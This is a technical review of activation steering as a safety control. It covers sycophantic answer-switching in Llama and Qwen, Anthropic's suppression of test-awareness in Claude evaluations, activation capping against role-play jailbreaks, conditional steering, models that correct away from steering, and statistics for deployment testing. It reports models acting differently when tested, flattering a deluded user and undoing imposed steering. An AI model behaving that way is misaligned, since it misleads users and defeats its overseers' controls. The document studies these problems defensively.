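Qwen switched to a wrong answer most often after "Are you sure?", and Llama did so most often after the emotional appeal. In comparisons on the same questions, Qwen switched after only one of the two objections 45 times, 32 times for "Are you sure?" and 13 for the emotional appeal. Llama did so 40 times, 32 for the emotional appeal and 8 for "Are you sure?". Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

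Llama often responded to "Are you sure?" by dropping its answer without choosing another. If those cases count as giving in, Llama gave up 52% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 60% after the emotional appeal, which halves the gap between the two objections. Qwen's gap hardly changes. Each kind of objection had only one wording, so the models may be reacting to particular phrases more than to doubt or emotion.

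Aamir and Bin Adil conjecture that post-training on different data rewarded different kinds of deference. They call this speculative, and their experiment doesn't test it. The two models differ in many other ways; for example, Meta made Llama-3.2-1B partly by distillation from larger Llama models. The researchers suggest comparing each model with its base version, which would at least show whether the preference existed before post-training.

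The crossover could still distort tests of steering. A sycophancy vector has more errors to correct in Qwen than in Llama when the test uses only "Are you sure?", but more in Llama when it uses only the emotional appeal.

### Building a model to be steered

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, changed the recipe deliberately. An ordinary model has to guess from the preceding text $x$ what kind of text $f$ it is continuing, so its prediction for the next token $t$ is an average over the possibilities:

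$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_f p(t \mid x, f)\,p(f \mid x).$$

A few sentences in a different style can shift the guess $p(f \mid x)$ and lead the model to continue in that style. The team therefore supplied $f$ during pretraining through a separate channel, as a list of features present or absent in the upcoming passage. The part of the model that writes text can read this list but not alter it, and one steers the model by changing the list.

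A 400-million-parameter model built this way was easier to steer than an ordinary model of the same size trained with a matched recipe, and the steering was harder to reverse with adversarial prompts. Steerability can therefore depend on pretraining. But the ordinary model has no such channel, so the comparison changes the intervention as well as the recipe. It doesn't explain why the same method works on Llama and fails on Qwen.

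### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive test would start from one base model, apply several post-training recipes, and give every resulting model the same intervention with the same amount of tuning. Some of these models already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists six 7-billion-parameter models that the OLMo developers made by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT or DPO. Their rewards cover mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks. Steering these models would show whether the kind of reward affects how they respond to the intervention.

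Testing Clark's explanation would require new training runs. One could repeat the Instruct branch with and without its safety data, keeping the number of examples equal, and train each version several times with different seeds. This is feasible with small models. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran part of the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then gave the altered model and its control identical SFT, DPO and RL.

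Every model should get the same number of candidate layers and relative strengths, with settings chosen on one set of questions and scored on another. Each model should also be tested with the base model's vector, random vectors of equal length, and a plain prompt. If results differ more between recipes than between repeated runs of one recipe, the recipe is a cause. If a model's own vector fails but the base model's works, the example prompts no longer produce a good vector after post-training. If both vectors fail but the prompt works, the model can still change its behavior, but not through the directions tested.

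Comparing models trained from a single base can't show the effects of pretraining or architecture. Testing for those effects would require applying the same post-training to a Llama base and a Qwen base. If the two models still responded differently to the same intervention, post-training data could not fully explain the difference between the families.

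## Trials as safety controls and what deployment would require

Until experiments identify why interventions transfer inconsistently, developers have to judge an intervention by testing it on the model they want to control. They also need to hold a safeguard to a higher standard than a research tool. Researchers can learn from a steering vector that works on 60% of questions, but a safeguard with the same success rate would let through 40% of harmful answers.

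### How Anthropic has used steering

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documented several uses of steering, mostly in pre-release tests. A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested than it would with real users. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and observed how its behavior changed. It also studied what training had changed by using "logit diff amplification", which enlarges the difference between two models' logits, much as contrastive decoding does.

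In 2026, Anthropic repeated the suppression tests on Claude Opus 4.6, including in evaluations of deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports that steering against the model's awareness of a grader changed how it communicated in coding tasks. If steering fails in such a test, the developer may draw the wrong conclusion about the model, but no user is relying on the steering for protection.

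Anthropic may also have used steering as a safeguard in a released model for a few days. The company released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with hidden safeguards against requests to help build frontier language models. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the safeguards would make Fable less effective "through methods such as" changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The system card's wording leaves unclear whether steering vectors were actually in use.

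After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible and send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison also quoted. The dispute was about secrecy, so the reversal is little evidence of whether the interventions worked. Unusually, they were meant to make the model less effective, so worse answers were not the problem they would be when steering for honesty. But early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

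The replacement safeguards use classifiers to detect requests on restricted topics. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the Opus model and the user receives a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's current safeguards mentions neither steering nor contrastive decoding. These documents cover only one developer, so they don't show what other laboratories do with their shipped models.

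### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed a form of steering that could run all the time in a deployed model. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They averaged the residual stream over each character's answers, then subtracted the average for fully played characters from the average for each model's usual assistant role. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

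In simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, all three models drifted away from the assistant end of this axis. In one example, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user a pioneer.

Activation capping limits this drift. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a threshold, the rule is

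$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

The rule sets a minimum, even though it is called capping. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$. A residual stream of (2, 5) has a component of 2 along the axis, so capping raises it to (3, 5). A residual stream of (4, 5) has a component of 4, which is already above the threshold, so it stays the same. Ordinary steering with $\alpha = 1$ would change both, to (3, 5) and (5, 5).

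Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama. For each model, they measured how far 912,000 sampled responses lay along the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and ability in both models. That threshold was also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so capping probably edits some responses that were fine.

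Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The percentile carried over from one model to the other, but the axis, the numerical threshold and the layers did not.

With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each of which told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Such prompts had worked between 65% and 89% of the time on the three unmodified models. A 60% reduction from those rates would still leave harmful answers to about 26% to 36% of the prompts.

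Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. They chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they reported results. The safety gain is far too large to result from this overlap, but a small loss of ability could have gone unnoticed. They also replayed several harmful conversations with capping on. In the one about AI sentience, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs and answered more cautiously.

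The axis is only a rough guide to harm. When Qwen first played a character and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis during the first answer correlated moderately with how often it complied. The characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so capping can't distinguish between them by distance alone. The tests also left out reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Lu and colleagues describe putting the method into production as an open challenge.

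### Thresholds set in English

Capping depends on where a model's normal behavior lies along the axis, and that position can change with the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two independent English axes had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while other languages' similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of the low Swahili figure, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.89.

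They then measured the model's usual state in each language against the English axis and threshold, averaged over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues capped. English was the only language above the threshold. In the other 30, capping would push the model toward the assistant end even when it was behaving normally. The push would be largest in languages with little text on the web, where earlier research found jailbreaks more effective.

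Yoo and colleagues didn't run capping in those languages, so its effect on answers is unknown. A stronger push might make the model safer where it is weakest or make ordinary answers worse. Either way, a cap tuned in English would be a different intervention in Swahili.

The direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. In nine languages, steering toward the assistant end lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23% at the highest strength tested, and at that strength a language's own axis did about as well as the English one. Steering the other way with the own-language axis raised the harmful rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than with the English axis. The researchers scaled the steering strength to the norm of the residual stream in each language. Their prompts were machine translations that no person had checked, which may have added some differences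 between languages.

### Steering only when a trigger fires

Capping leaves an activation alone if it is already above the threshold. Conditional steering makes a similar decision for a whole prompt. It compares the prompt's activations $h_p$ with a condition vector $u$, computed from examples where the intervention should apply, and steers only if the two are similar enough:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_p, u) > \theta, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

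Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using it instead of their filter for disruptive settings. When they steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, conditional steering kept the full effect of unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It was also usually the most effective option against hallucination and added few side effects. On texts that contradict themselves, applying one steering method conditionally reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5%, although the filtered version of that method had made Gemma's overall hallucination score worse.

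Conditional steering did worse on social bias because the questions used to measure bias looked much like the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the trigger, so the trigger fired too often. A trigger also can't make the steering vector more precise. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to keep Llama faithful to texts in its prompt, the model became easier to jailbreak, far more biased and worse at moral judgment.

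When few requests need steering, even a fairly accurate trigger can fire mostly on the wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests need steering, and the trigger catches 95% of them but also fires on 1% of the rest. It will steer 95 requests that need it and 999 that don't. About nine in ten steered requests would then be exposed to side effects without needing the intervention. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic as well as on a balanced test set.

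### Models that correct themselves under steering

An intervention can also lose its effect partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models toward irrelevant topics while they answered 38 how-to questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while a steering vector pushed it toward body positions. It first described standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to optics.

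Llama-3.3-70B visibly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The largest model was the most resistant, but the test included only one model of that size, so its architecture or training could be responsible rather than its size.

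These restarts don't require the model to detect the steering itself, since reading off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger them. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected course in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. When steering continued, the text's average relevance score was 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. The on-topic words account for only about half of the recovery.

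The same process could weaken a helpful intervention. If a safety vector makes an answer look out of place, the model may correct it as a mistake and return to its unsteered answer. The model cannot distinguish a developer's vector from an attacker's. An instruction to stay on topic raised the rate of successful correction in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%, so such an instruction in a developer's system prompt could counteract the developer's own steering.

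Recovery from steering has yet to be shown for safety behaviors. The study used deliberately irrelevant vectors, whereas steering toward honesty or caution may produce nothing that looks like a mistake. But the study counted only restarts that the model announced, so it would have missed any silent recovery.

### Prompting as the baseline

A developer can simply use a prompt to tell a model to behave differently. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered toward as many as 500 concepts and varied the steering strength where the method allowed. At each strength, they measured how clearly the answers expressed the concept and compared this with the average of eleven side effects, in areas including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias and jailbreaks.

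The main baseline was a short prompt that a language model wrote for each concept. Some activation methods made the model express the concept more strongly than this prompt did, but none did so on either model without causing more side effects. Steering can still be useful when a developer needs a stronger effect and can accept those side effects.

The team also tested whether the effects carried over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These results cover four of the methods on Gemma-2-2B. DiffMean adds an average difference, much as CAA does. A-PSR learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a vector from a description of the concept. A judge model scored concept and relevance, each from 0 to 2.

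| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

All four methods produced about as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but the answers lost more relevance. For HyperSteer and DiffMean, the loss more than doubled. A test that measured only the target behavior would have suggested that these methods transferred perfectly.

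Both models belong to the same family, so the ranking may differ on Llama or Qwen. Yang and colleagues also applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about three-quarters of the way up the smaller model and halfway up the larger one. Searching for the best layer in each model might have improved some methods' results. The concepts came from features found inside Gemma, and most safety behaviors are harder to define than a topic or a style.

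The comparison also leaves out one possible advantage of steering. A user can argue with a prompt or try to override it, but can't directly edit a vector inside the model. To find out whether this makes steering more robust, a developer would have to test the prompted and steered models on the same adversarial prompts. Prompting is still the natural baseline because it takes few resources, works without access to activations, and uses instructions that people can read.

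### A deployment test

The evidence suggests a test that a developer could run before relying on any of these methods:

1. **Fix the system.** Record the exact model version, system prompt, decoding method and numerical precision. Two Llama models with the same base but different post-training responded very differently to the same refusal vector, so a family name is not specific enough.
2. **Tune, then freeze.** Choose the vector, layers, strength and any trigger threshold on one set of prompts. Compare strengths relative to the residual stream, since raw multipliers can give different doses in different models. Decide what counts as a pass before looking at the test data, then leave the settings alone.
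3. **Test on new data.** Include new wordings, topics and languages, long conversations, and prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguard. Let the model write freely if it will do so in use. In Raj's tests, only 9 of 24 steered settings passed on new questions under the strictest limit on lost ability.
4. **Run the controls.** Compare the intervention with the unmodified model, a carefully written prompt, random directions of the same length, and vectors from shuffled labels. For contrastive decoding, include greedy decoding, the plausibility constraint alone, and a fixed push toward the favored answer.
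5. **Measure side effects.** Test abilities and safety behaviors that the intervention is supposed to leave alone. Count right answers that became wrong separately from wrong answers that became right. Siu and colleagues found that the same kind of steering moved political answers left in one model and right in another.
6. **Repeat after every update.** A new checkpoint, system prompt or supported language can change the result. Start by testing the old settings, then tune again if they fail, and use fresh test questions each time.

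The first and last steps require the most resources because each version of a model needs its own evidence. This makes a method that needs no retraining somewhat less appealing. But the tests can run automatically, and a developer who already evaluates each release could add them to those evaluations.

### What 300 clean trials would show

Suppose a frozen intervention passes 300 independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that still gives it at least a 5% chance is

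$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

After 300 trials with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. At a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

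The limit applies only to that model and to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test. A test of 300 ordinary English questions can't establish the limit for questions in Swahili or for an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent trials, because a weakness to one prompt can show up in all ten answers. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

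Freezing the settings matters for the same reason. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If 20 settings all fail at this rate and each is tested separately, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 63%.

A clean result also can't show that the intervention had any effect. If the unmodified model fails 0.5% of the time, it has a 22% chance of passing the same 300 trials. The developer has to compare both versions on the same prompts, with enough difficult ones that the unmodified model fails regularly.

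### One layer among several

These methods are easiest to justify when other safeguards remain in place. Unlike a classifier that blocks requests, they can make a reply safer without withholding it. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant role, the models usually engaged with harmful questions but redirected to harmless answers. In their replayed conversations with distressed users, the capped models kept offering support and encouraged contact with other people. Blocking or rerouting the whole conversation might serve such users less well.

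How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and capping fails to stop 40% of them. If the failures are independent, only 4% get past both. If capping also fails on every request the classifier misses, the full 10% still get through. Developers can measure this overlap by testing capping on the requests the classifier missed.

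*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, argues that steering will become less useful as models improve. It says steering works only within a range of strengths, because the model recovers if the push is too weak and loses ability if it is too strong. In a small test, its author tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The usable range was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

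The test used one simple method, a few factual questions and five short programming problems. The author thinks that a specific false fact may be unusually hard to steer toward, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. Commenters argued that better methods could keep up with larger models. The author replied that safety would then depend on always finding a better method in time. This dependence is a good reason not to make steering the only protection, even though the experiment is weak evidence of a general trend.

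Developers could also read the activations without changing them. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's position on the Assistant Axis in real time to detect drift. A developer could send a drifting conversation to another model or to a human reviewer, and a false alarm would not distort the first model's answer. The threshold would still need to be calibrated separately for each language. On Qwen3-32B, the English threshold would flag normal behavior in the 30 other languages as drift.
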